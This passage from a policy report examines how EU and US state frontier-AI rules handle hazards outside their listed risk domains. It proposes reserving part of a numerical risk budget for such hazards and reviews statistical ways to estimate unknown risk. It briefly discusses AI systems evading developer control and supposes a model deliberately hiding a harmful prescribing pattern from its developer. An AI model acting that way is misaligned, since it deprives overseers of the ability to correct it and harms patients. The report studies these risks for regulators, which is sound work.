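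Measure 4.1 then requires the company to decide whether each risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, the company must define measurable tiers based at least partly on what the model can do, including one tier that the model has not reached. For any other risk, if tiers are unsuitable, it may "define other appropriate systemic risk acceptance criteria". This flexibility helps when nobody has a good way to measure the risk yet, but it also makes it easier for a company to choose criteria that its model already meets, although the company has to justify them to the AI Office.

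The company must include a safety margin that allows for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessments and the safeguards. The margin covers only risks that the company has identified, so it is not a reserve for unlisted hazards. The Code comes closer to limiting total risk by requiring the company to judge whether "the overall systemic risk" is acceptable. But it sets no numerical limit, and the company makes that judgement by applying its criteria to the risks it has identified.

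Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. A fifth risk can therefore stop a release, a much stronger consequence than an entry on a company's watch list.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Act also allows outside experts to raise a hazard that a company has missed or played down. Article 90, *Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (European Union, 2024), lets a panel of these experts send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". The risk doesn't have to be one of the four specified risks, and this ground for an alert doesn't mention the most advanced capabilities. But the panel must identify a definite hazard, because the alert has to give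 the relevant facts and the reasons for concern.

The panel has 60 members who serve two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The European Union's *Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires at least a simple majority of members to support an alert, which means 31 votes when every seat is filled. This requirement protects companies from alerts based on one expert's speculation, but it could delay an alert about a hazard that only a few specialists understand.

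The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert. The Act's *Recital 163* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, which include demanding information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluating the model.

Someone also has to notice the hazard. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the Code's drafting warned that at the AI Office "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They recommended a technical foresight unit, regular reviews of the Code, such as every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases.

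### Enforcement so far

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes one group of requests about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another about copyright and training data. Neither group, as described, concerned a particular hazard outside the specified four, though replies about monitoring could reveal one.

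There is a small sign that the Commission looks beyond the four specified risks. In reporting the start of enforcement, the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) lists "threats to fundamental rights" as a systemic risk alongside them. Fundamental rights are one of the five types in Appendix 1.1, so this fits the open reading of the Code, although a news summary is weak evidence of how the Commission would decide a case. The Commission's October 2026 report on responsibilities does not cover identifying further risks.

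EU lawmakers have turned two of the appendix's examples into specific bans. From 2 December 2026, the bans will cover AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. Both harms were already familiar, so the bans show that an open category can lead to a specific rule, but not that it can help people identify new harms.

### The closed definitions in three US states

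California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a certain amount of harm. The floor is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following":

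- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human did it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute's list is closed, with no "such as" and no final item for similar conduct. A risk has to meet the harm floor and also involve one of the three kinds of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents the floor and the three kinds of conduct as four bullets, so a reader could mistake them for alternatives.

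Parts of the list are narrower than the usual names of the risk domains suggest. An attack may not count if human hackers closely direct the model, because the model then has meaningful human oversight. Mass manipulation has no entry of its own. The blackout from the refrigeration plants in the previous section would probably not count either, even with more than 1,000 deaths, because every copy of the model was doing what its owner asked. The third item is wider, and could cover a disaster caused by a model that escapes its developer's control, even if nobody has described the route by which it happens.

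New York's and Illinois's laws have the same list and floors as California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that a compromise with the governor replaced much of New York's original text with California's. The resulting law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the Illinois definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

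All three statutes require large developers to publish a framework, assess catastrophic risk and report on it. These duties cover only catastrophic risk as the statutes define it, so developers do not have to set thresholds for hazards outside that definition or assess them. The duty to report incidents is slightly wider, since it covers a loss of control that injures even one person.

The states differ in how they review the statute.

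| State | When the review is due | What it may recommend |
|---|---|---|
| California | By 1 January 2027, then yearly | Changes to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" |
| New York | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Any update to the Act |
| Illinois | By 1 January 2029, then yearly | Any update to the Act |

California's review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which is the definition that matters most for unlisted hazards. In all three states, the legislature would have to pass any change to the list. New York's regulator can make rules, including extra reporting requirements, but only to implement the Act, so it probably could not add a fourth kind of conduct.

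A developer could still write its own catch-all clause, though these laws may not make it enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to comply with its own framework, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for a repeated violation. But both statutes define a framework as a set of protocols for managing "catastrophic risks", so a company could argue that a clause about anything else isn't legally part of the framework, even if it appears in the same document.

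### A slow harm under each law

Suppose a new frontier model is good enough that clinics let it adjust long-term prescriptions without a doctor checking each change. It tends to favour two common drugs that, taken together, damage the kidneys over about five years. Ten million patients end up taking both. The damage eventually raises each patient's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 per year, or 1,000 deaths a year in total. A clinic with 2,000 of these patients would see one extra death every five years and would probably suspect nothing.

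Before release, an employee who used to work in drug safety warns that the model might do this. In the EU, the warning helps make the harm reasonably foreseeable, and public health is one of the five types, so the risk goes on the company's list. There is a good case that the new capability creates the risk, because clinics would not have let an older model prescribe unsupervised. The company might still argue that the risk isn't specific to the most advanced capabilities, since an older model could have recommended the same drugs. The slow onset doesn't exclude the risk, and the model's wide reach and the lasting damage both count towards treating it as systemic.

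Capability tiers would work poorly for this risk, since a more capable model might prescribe more safely. The company could instead limit how often the model departs from clinical guidelines, with a margin for error in the tests. If the model exceeds the limit, the company could require a doctor to approve every change until it has fixed the problem.

If the employee had said nothing, the outcome would have been less certain. The company would still have had to search, but a reasonable search might have missed the effect. By the time the deaths appeared, the model might no longer have been among the most advanced, and the company could have argued that its capabilities were no longer "high-impact". The Act's definition gives this argument some support, but the Code weakens it by calling for an interpretation that serves the Code's purpose.

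In California, the deaths each year would be about twenty times the floor. But they would come from millions of separate prescriptions, which are hard to describe as a single incident. Even if a court treated the model's release as one incident, the model would not have helped to build a weapon or evaded anyone's control, and a mistaken prescription is not murder or assault. SB 53 would therefore not require the company to assess the risk beforehand or report the deaths afterwards.

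The result is the same in New York and Illinois. Illinois requires an annual independent audit from 2028, but the auditor checks compliance with the statute, which does not cover this harm. Medical regulation or liability law might apply instead. If the model had deliberately hidden the pattern from its developer, it might count as having evaded control, even though the same patients would have died.

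### Choosing between open and closed definitions

With a closed list, a company knows what it has to do before it trains a model, and an attorney general has something definite to prove, which matters when the penalty is a large fine. Under the Code, the AI Office would have to show that a company's search or its criteria were not "appropriate", and competent experts could disagree about that.

Open duties can also be expensive. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a systemic risk. A company that treated a dozen further risks as systemic and evaluated them one after another would need 240 business days, nearly a working year. It could run them in parallel, but it would still need more staff and outside evaluators. The company itself decides which risks are systemic, so it has a financial reason to find few. The Code's chairs wanted to limit the burden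 by applying the duties only to risks specific to frontier AI, and they assumed that the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A closed definition is also easy for other states to copy. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers, urged by industry lobbyists, were seeking a "de facto" national standard. Companies then have one definition to follow, but any hazard that California's drafters missed in 2025 is now missing from all three laws. The laws' lists also cover much the same domains as companies' own frameworks, so the laws help least where those frameworks are weakest.

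Legislators may be slow to add a new hazard to a closed list, though supporters of such lists can argue that they will act once the hazard becomes clear. Illinois did move quickly. Lawmakers announced the bill on 13 May 2026, and the governor signed it 54 days later. But the duty to publish a framework begins only in 2028, and lawmakers had two existing statutes to copy. When a new hazard appeared, they would have no model text and might not agree about the danger.

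A state could keep the numerical floors but make the three kinds of conduct examples, and replace "a single incident" with harm from the same cause within any 12 months. The prescription case would then count, but so would some ordinary product failures that other regulators already handle, which is a reason to attach a lighter duty to unlisted hazards. The law could require companies to search for them once a year, publish what they found and explain their response, with fines for failing to search or for misreporting the results. An attorney general could prove either violation without proving that the hazard was catastrophic.

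## Reserving part of a total risk budget

A total risk budget sets a numerical limit on overall risk, which the EU's Code of Practice does not do. Whoever sets the budget can reserve part of it for unlisted hazards.

### The budget rule

Write $B$ for the total risk budget, $L_1, \dots, L_n$ for the limits on the listed domains, and $S$ for the reserve. The rule is

$$L_1 + \dots + L_n + S \;\le\; B .$$

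A company can appear to follow this rule and still exceed its risk budget, because tests provide very little evidence about whether the risk from unlisted hazards stays within the reserve.

The limits can only be added together if they all refer to the same outcome, period and set of models. For example, each could limit the probability that a company's models cause an event that kills at least 1,000 people in a given year. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a threshold that only counts harm within 12 months could miss it. They also recommend stating any increase in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

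It matters which models a budget covers, because the risks allowed under separate budgets add up. If ten companies each have a budget of 1 in 10,000 per year, together they may impose a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per year. Risk also adds up within a company that applies the full budget to each new model separately. A regulator who wants to limit the risk to society therefore has to divide the total among companies before any company divides its share among domains.

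Some harms don't fit into a shared budget. Ziosi and colleagues note that economic damage, physical injury, loss of trust and violations of rights may seem impossible to measure on one scale. A budget for events that kill 1,000 people doesn't cover mass discrimination, and its reserve covers only unlisted causes of such events. A drafter can set separate limits for other harms instead of inventing a way to convert rights violations into deaths.

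### Why the limits can be added

Hazards overlap, but adding their probabilities is still safe. For any two events $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) .$$

Suppose the probability of a biological catastrophe is 3 in 100,000 per year, and the probability of a catastrophe from loss of control is the same. Scenarios in which a model escapes control and then makes a pathogen belong to both domains. If their probability is 1 in 100,000 per year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5 in 100,000. Adding the two domain probabilities gives 6 in 100,000 because it counts the shared scenarios twice. The overlap can't be negative, so the sum is never too low, and it can be used without knowing how closely the hazards are related.

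However, adding the domains' figures together cannot correct a figure that was already too low. In the earlier example of a break-in at a firm that screens orders for genetic material, the biology team might assume that the screening works, while the cyber team assumes that the break-in would kill nobody. Neither team's figure would include the combined route, which uses up part of the reserve unless someone adds it to one of the domains.

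A probability budget also treats an event that kills 1,000 people the same as one that kills 10 million. A budget for expected harm accounts for size by multiplying each possible harm by its probability and adding the results. Expected harms add up exactly, whether or not the hazards are independent. For example, if two hazards each have a 1 in 100 chance of killing 1,000 people this year, each contributes 10 expected deaths. The total is 20 whether they always occur together (a 1 in 100 chance of 2,000 deaths) or never do (a 2 in 100 chance of 1,000 deaths).

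Reserving part of a total risk budget works only if analysts count every death exactly once. A cyberattack that closes hospitals during an epidemic may cause more deaths than the two events would have caused separately, and analysts have to assign those extra deaths to one of the domains.

Expected harm is hard to use for a reserve, because one remote possibility can outweigh everything else. A 1 in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and nobody can say whether unlisted hazards carry a risk like that. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators more often set several limits, each for a different number of deaths. An AI risk budget could similarly have one total for events that kill at least 1,000 people and a much smaller total for events that kill at least a million, with a reserve in each.

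### An illustrative budget

Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a company's models cause a catastrophe. The regulator gives 30% of this budget to chemical and biological weapons, 20% to cyberattack and 30% to loss of control, and keeps 20% as the reserve. These numbers are all invented, and the total is not especially strict. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, a British safety commission considered a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for accidents that kill 1,000 people during the transport of dangerous substances, and 1 in a million acceptable.

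The table compares this budget with two common mistakes. All figures are chances in 100,000 per year.

| | With a 20% reserve | With no reserve | With the full total for each domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | 3 | 3.75 | 10 |
| Cyberattack | 2 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Loss of control | 3 | 3.75 | 10 |
| Unlisted hazards | 2 | 0 | No limit |
| Total permitted | 10 | 10 | 30, plus unlisted hazards |

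If a company reserves none of its total risk budget for unlisted hazards, the listed domains can use all of it. If they do, the company stays within the budget only if unlisted hazards carry no risk, which is implausible. For example, if the budget is 10 in 100,000 and unlisted hazards carry a risk of 2 in 100,000, the total could reach 12 in 100,000 even though every domain is within its limit.

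The other mistake is to apply the whole budget of 1 in 10,000 to each domain separately. It is an easier mistake to make, because each team can correctly report that its own risk is below the limit. The three domains' combined risk may then reach three times the budget, before counting unlisted hazards. Adding a fourth domain would raise the permitted total to 4 in 10,000, so the framework would allow more risk as it covered more domains.

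Koessler and colleagues state that a threshold should be stricter when it covers fewer scenarios, and illustrate this with American rocket launches. Launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast pressure. To simplify licensing, regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, close to the old sum of 90. A launch company can now accept more risk from debris if it reduces the risk from toxic release. But the new limit covers only the three named scenarios, so the extra 10 in a million is not a reserve for other hazards.

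### How aviation divided its target

The limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for catastrophic failures of aircraft systems was originally a share of a larger budget. The calculation appears in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older piece of European guidance. The overall target was that system failures should prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely no more than once in 10 million flight-hours. But nobody could check a design against that target without analysing all the aircraft's systems together. The guidance therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions of this kind. Each condition gets an equal share:

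$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight-hour.}$$

Engineers can then check each condition separately. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, gives the same derivation.

The figure of 100 is assumed rather than counted from a list. If engineers identify 60 conditions in a new aircraft, these may together contribute up to 60 billionths of risk per flight-hour, which leaves an effective reserve of 40 billionths, or 40%, for conditions the engineers have missed. If they identify 150, the limits add up to one and a half times the target and leave no reserve. In both cases, a newly discovered condition gets the same limit as the others, and nobody has to renegotiate the existing shares.

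The weakness is that engineers design only for the conditions they know about. If they miss one that occurs once in a million flight-hours, its rate alone is ten times the overall target, no matter how many shares of the budget are left over.

Regulators therefore don't rely on the division alone. The US aviation regulator's guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, with very narrow exceptions. Even a failure with a calculated probability below one in a billion is unacceptable if experience suggests that it can happen. The FAA has kept the numerical values since the 1970s because, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, they have led to acceptable safety in service. But it does not treat them as goals for the accident rate, and it may accept a calculated value up to three times the limit. If all 100 conditions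 were at three times the limit, the total would be 3 in 10 million.

Aviation regulators also keep some risks out of the calculation. The FAA exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability rules because too many factors affect how an evacuation unfolds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which contains guidance from the EU aviation regulator EASA, treats crew error similarly. No validated method can reliably predict how likely crews are to make errors, so manufacturers have to design equipment that discourages errors, helps crews notice and correct them, or keeps the aircraft safe when they happen.

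Aviation regulators divided a risk budget among failures whose probability engineers could calculate, and used design rules for the others. A reserve for unlisted AI hazards has to cover risks whose probability cannot be calculated, so the aviation precedent is of limited use for AI.

The assumption of 100 conditions is also easier to defend for an aircraft than for a general-purpose AI model. Engineers can go through an aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each failed. They also study events such as fires and bird strikes, which can disable several systems at once. The manufacturer builds to an approved design, airlines follow approved procedures, and if engineers had missed a large number of conditions, decades of flights would probably have revealed them. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of functions. Its users keep finding new uses for it, and some users are trying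 to cause harm.

A drafter could still copy the method. If AI had ten equally dangerous hazards and a framework listed three, the reserve would be 70% of the budget. If AI had only four such hazards, the reserve would be 25%. But there is no service record from which to estimate the number of hazards, so the drafter would have to estimate it another way.

### Whether to publish a number for unlisted risk

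In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer call for AI companies to publish estimates for every source of catastrophic risk, including sources nobody has identified. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which publishes these pieces as their authors' own views. They reviewed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that none provided for assigning any probabilities. The first four companies have since revised theirs.

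One argument is that a company that keeps building more capable models must believe the total risk is low enough. Unidentified hazards are part of that total, so the company already relies on a belief about them, and outsiders should be able to examine that belief. The company should also state how much residual risk it would accept and explain how it reached its numbers. If it won't do this in public, it should at least do so in closed sessions with auditors and regulators who have the power to stop dangerous work.

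For a drafter, the most useful objection from Collman and colleagues is that Anthropic's old duty did not cover the combined risk of omitted threat models. It required Anthropic to show only that none of them individually carried substantial risk. Suppose a company has left out 50 threat models, each with a 1 in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe. None looks substantial, but together they could carry an annual risk of 5 in 100,000, two and a half times the reserve in the illustrative budget.

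Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is very likely if AI development continues, and they suspect that publishing honest estimates would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. But the case for disclosure doesn't depend on this forecast, since a company that considers the risk tiny should find it easier to publish its estimate.

In an earlier paper, Koessler and colleagues also favour explicit limits on risk. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see an estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Using the same units for every domain also helps the company put its safety effort where the risk is. But they distrust current estimates, because there have been few incidents to learn from and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. For now, Koessler and colleagues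 want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. For example, a company that exceeded a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out more tests.

The two groups therefore disagree more about how much should depend on numbers than about whether to use them. Koessler and colleagues' doubts apply most strongly to unlisted hazards. Analysts who estimate cyber risk can at least study past attacks, but no comparable record exists for a hazard that nobody has identified.

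A regulator can set a reserve without resolving this disagreement, because the reserve is a decision about how much risk to allow. Checking whether the reserve is large enough does require an estimate of the risk it covers. Collman and colleagues' example of a usable estimate is a 5% chance of catastrophe through pathways the company hasn't anticipated. If that were a yearly figure, it would be 2,500 times the illustrative reserve. The company could not close that gap by moving shares of the budget between domains, and would have to stop or openly defend a much larger budget.

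Ziosi and colleagues also note that the field has not worked out how to combine risks. Frameworks mostly cover the acceptability of each risk separately, and often include neither a judgement about the total risk nor a method for making one. It is especially unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

Under the budget rule it should, provided that each domain's limit is binding on its own. Ziosi and colleagues also describe an established alternative, which accepts a higher risk in one place if risk elsewhere falls by at least as much. A company could then exceed its cyber limit by 1 in 100,000 if its biological risk was at least that far below the biological limit. This is reasonable when both estimates are good. When they are poor, the company can appear to offset the excess by making its biological estimate more optimistic, so binding limits are safer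 for now.

### Objections to a reserve

A 20% reserve sets how much risk from unlisted hazards the regulator will allow. It is not an estimate of the actual risk, and nobody knows whether those hazards carry 2% of the total or 90%. A company that claimed the unlisted risk actually is 2 in 100,000 would therefore be making a serious mistake of false precision. Omitting the reserve would not avoid choosing a number, because it would set the allowance for unlisted hazards at zero. Collman and colleagues add that even an order-of-magnitude guess is useful, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance.

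The exact share also matters less than it seems. Doubling the reserve from 20% to 40% would lower the cyber limit from 2 to 1.5 in 100,000, and the estimate of cyber risk may well be wrong by more than that. The company should report its estimate of unlisted risk as a range. If the range runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the company doesn't know whether it is within the reserve of 2 in 100,000. It should say so and take precautions rather than use the middle of the range, which would hide this uncertainty.

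A stronger objection is that nobody can enforce a reserve. Regulators cannot measure the risk from unlisted hazards. Waiting for accidents would not help, because a company whose total risk was 1 in 1,000 per year, ten times the illustrative total, would still have about a 98% chance of going 20 years without a catastrophe.

A regulator can enforce the limits that the reserve places on the listed risks. It can check that those limits add up to no more than 80% of the budget, that the company derived its capability thresholds from them, and that nobody changed the shares after seeing test results. To make low estimates harder to produce, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors estimate the separate steps of a scenario, or that regulators make their own estimates. These checks keep the listed risks from using the whole budget, but they don't keep the unlisted risk within the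 reserve. To do that, a regulator has to require measures that reduce unlisted risk directly, much as the FAA requires design features where it cannot calculate a probability.

The last objection is that companies will use the reserve for listed domains. Suppose a new model's estimated cyber risk is 3 in 100,000, against a limit of 2 in 100,000. The easiest solution is to raise the cyber limit by taking 1 in 100,000 from the reserve. The total is still 1 in 10,000, and no team loses anything, because no team is responsible for unlisted hazards. But the allowance for those hazards has halved without any evidence that they have become less dangerous.

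A simple rule against such transfers would let the company draw on the reserve only when it adds a new hazard to its list, and never to cover an overrun in a domain that already has a limit. People with no role in the release should have to approve any change, and the company should publish the old and new shares. The company could still lower its cyber estimate to 2 instead, but outsiders who see the estimate can at least challenge the reasons for it.

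### Whether anyone has adopted one

No AI developer or regulator appears to have adopted a numerical reserve for unlisted hazards. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave out even the safety margins that regulatory documents require, which suggests that a voluntary reserve would not last long under commercial pressure. A company would also have to publish its total risk budget before it could set aside a share of it, such as a fifth.

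## Estimating how much risk the reserve must cover

To check whether a reserve is large enough, a regulator needs an estimate of the risk from unlisted hazards. Analysts can base this estimate on a log of past incidents, a record with no catastrophes in it, the chance that their own analysis has left something out, or expert judgement. Each method produces a number but depends on something that nobody can yet check for AI. Analysts can compare each estimate with the illustrative reserve of 2 in 100,000 per year, which is a fifth of a total budget of 1 in 10,000.

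### Incident types that have come up only once

A company has logged 200 incidents involving its models and sorted them by type. Six of the types have come up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a type not yet in the log is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of types seen once and $n$ is the number of incidents.

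Six of the 200 incidents in the log are the only ones of their type, so each would have been new to someone who had seen the other 199. If the next incident comes from the same process, its chance of being new is also about 6 in 200. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they haven't caught before. It suits unlisted hazards because nobody has to know what the missing types are, or how many there are.

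*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to software releases and shows that it overestimates on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1% and the true figure 7.7%. But the estimate matched or exceeded the true figure in only 57% of the runs, so a regulator who treated a single estimate as an upper limit would often be wrong. With 200 incidents, the error can also be larger than the estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error at a little over $0.6/n$, which for 200 incidents means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points.

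Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, give an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal a new type of failure. Developers normally check results repeatedly and stop testing when they look good, which invalidates an ordinary 95% bound, but this one remains valid whenever they stop. The researchers tried it on records of real coding sessions with AI agents, in which failures had been sorted into 538 types with a language model's help. The chance that the next session would bring a new type of failure began at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. The method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance was below 10%.

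Even a very good estimate of this kind is not an estimate of catastrophic risk. To get from one to the other, an analyst needs two more numbers:

$$R_U \approx \lambda \times \frac{f_1}{n} \times q,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of incidents per year and $q$ is the chance that an incident of a new type is a catastrophe. If the company has 200 incidents a year, about six will be of new types. The risk stays within the reserve only if $q$ is below 1 in 300,000, and a log of 200 minor incidents contains almost no information about $q$. Li and colleagues concede the point. If harm has no upper limit, an event too rare for any sample to detect can still dominate the expected cost, and no method based on sampling can rule that out.

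The estimate fails outright if the process that generates incidents changes. A log from models that could only write text is of little use for estimating the risk from a model that operates pumps and refrigerators. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between test tasks and real ones, but only if the tester knows how large the difference is. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas argue that a defect hidden behind another cannot affect more people than the visible one, because only users who get past the first can meet the second. Their argument holds for one version of the software, but a more capable model lets users reach defects that earlier users could not.

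The way the company sorts its incidents matters too. If it files everything under "misuse" or "malfunction", hardly any type will appear only once, so the estimate will be low. If it treats every incident as unique, the estimate will be 100%. Merging repeat reports into one entry per problem also produces an estimate of 100%, so the log has to count every occurrence. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations that a machine-learning system has never encountered to those it has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. This version is less sensitive to a single stray report.

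This estimate is most useful to a company that tracks it over time. If the share of one-off types rises from 3% to 8% after a release, and the company hasn't changed how it sorts incidents, its list probably covers a smaller share of the model's hazards than before.

### What a clean record is worth

No AI system has yet killed 1,000 people in a single event, and developers may want credit for that. The rule of three shows how much credit they can have. If the yearly chance of an event is $p$ and the years are independent, the chance of no event in $n$ years is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest value of $p$ that a clean record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

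$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations may still have a true death rate of up to 3%.

Showing that a risk is below 2 in 100,000 per year therefore takes $3 / 0.00002 = 150{,}000$ system-years without a catastrophe. The illustrative budget covers everything one company deploys, so the "system" is the company's whole set of models and users. Ten companies operating for ten years without a catastrophe would provide 100 system-years. Even if the companies were comparable and independent, that would show only that the risk is below 3% per year, which is 1,500 times the reserve.

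Counting copies of a model instead does not show that a company's total risk is low. A company that ran 150,000 copies for a year without a catastrophe could put the annual risk below 2 in 100,000 per copy, but across all its copies that still allows an average of three catastrophes a year. The copies also aren't independent. They share weights and many flaws, so a condition that causes one copy to fail may cause all of them to fail.

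Proving safety by testing can require an impractical amount of driving, even when the hazard is listed and everyone knows how to recognise it, as with fatal car crashes. When American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it matched that rate, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. In *Driving to Safety*, those researchers, Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

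The same arithmetic limits safety tests on AI models. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a test of 520 harmful requests, the size of a widely used public set, in which the model never gives a harmful answer. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks the model is equally likely to give harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 such requests or 1 in 2,000. The clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%. If both rates were ten times higher, the same result would be strong evidence for the lower one, so such tests work well for common harms but poorly for rare ones. Even a clean result on 100,000 requests cannot halve the odds of the higher rate if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative is half as high. At 1.4 in 100,000, a service that answered 100 million similar requests a day would give 1,400 harmful answers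 daily.

Kaur also shows that skilled testing can be far more efficient than a fixed set of requests. If a team would find a harmful behaviour 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one, a single failed attempt to find it provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test requests at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. This comparison depends on knowing those two percentages. A company might estimate them for a listed hazard by trying the team on models with known flaws, but nobody can estimate them for an unlisted hazard, because nobody knows what it is.

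The rule of three also requires the system to stay the same, and fixing a fault changes it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They think testing can give confidence in the repair only if the software then runs for a long time without a failure. In their example of a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find the frequent faults first, and the rare ones take much longer. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. A developer that replaces its models every few months never gets nearly that much experience with one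 version.

A company can get more evidence from the same operating record by counting near misses. If 1 in 1,000 near misses would turn into a catastrophe, the company needs to show only that the chance of a near miss is below 2% per system-year, and 150 system-years without a near miss would show that. This adds an assumption, the 1-in-1,000 ratio, which must also hold for hazards that nobody has seen, some of which may cause a catastrophe with no near miss first.

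Adding these bounds together can overstate the total risk. Suppose a company has run 1,000 independent trials and watched for ten kinds of failure, none of which occurred. The bound for each kind is 0.3%, and the ten bounds add up to 3%. But because no trial produced a failure of any kind, the bound for all ten together is also 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue more broadly that it is "better to be candid than conservative". An upper bound can distort later calculations, so the analyst should use all the available information and carry the full range of uncertainty into the decision. For a total risk budget, that means using the bound to check other estimates and not entering it as the risk itself.

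### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the safety report instead of the record of accidents. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write $d$ for the chance that the argument is flawed, $r_0$ for the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $r_1$ for the risk if it is flawed. The overall risk is then

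$$r = (1-d)\,r_0 + d\,r_1.$$

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore adds a one in a million chance of catastrophe, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times higher than the report's figure. When a report gives a very low probability, most of the risk may come from the possibility that the report is wrong.

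For unlisted hazards, the flaw that matters is a missing hazard capable of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis has left one out, and a 1% chance per year of a catastrophe in that case, unlisted hazards carry a risk of

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}.$$

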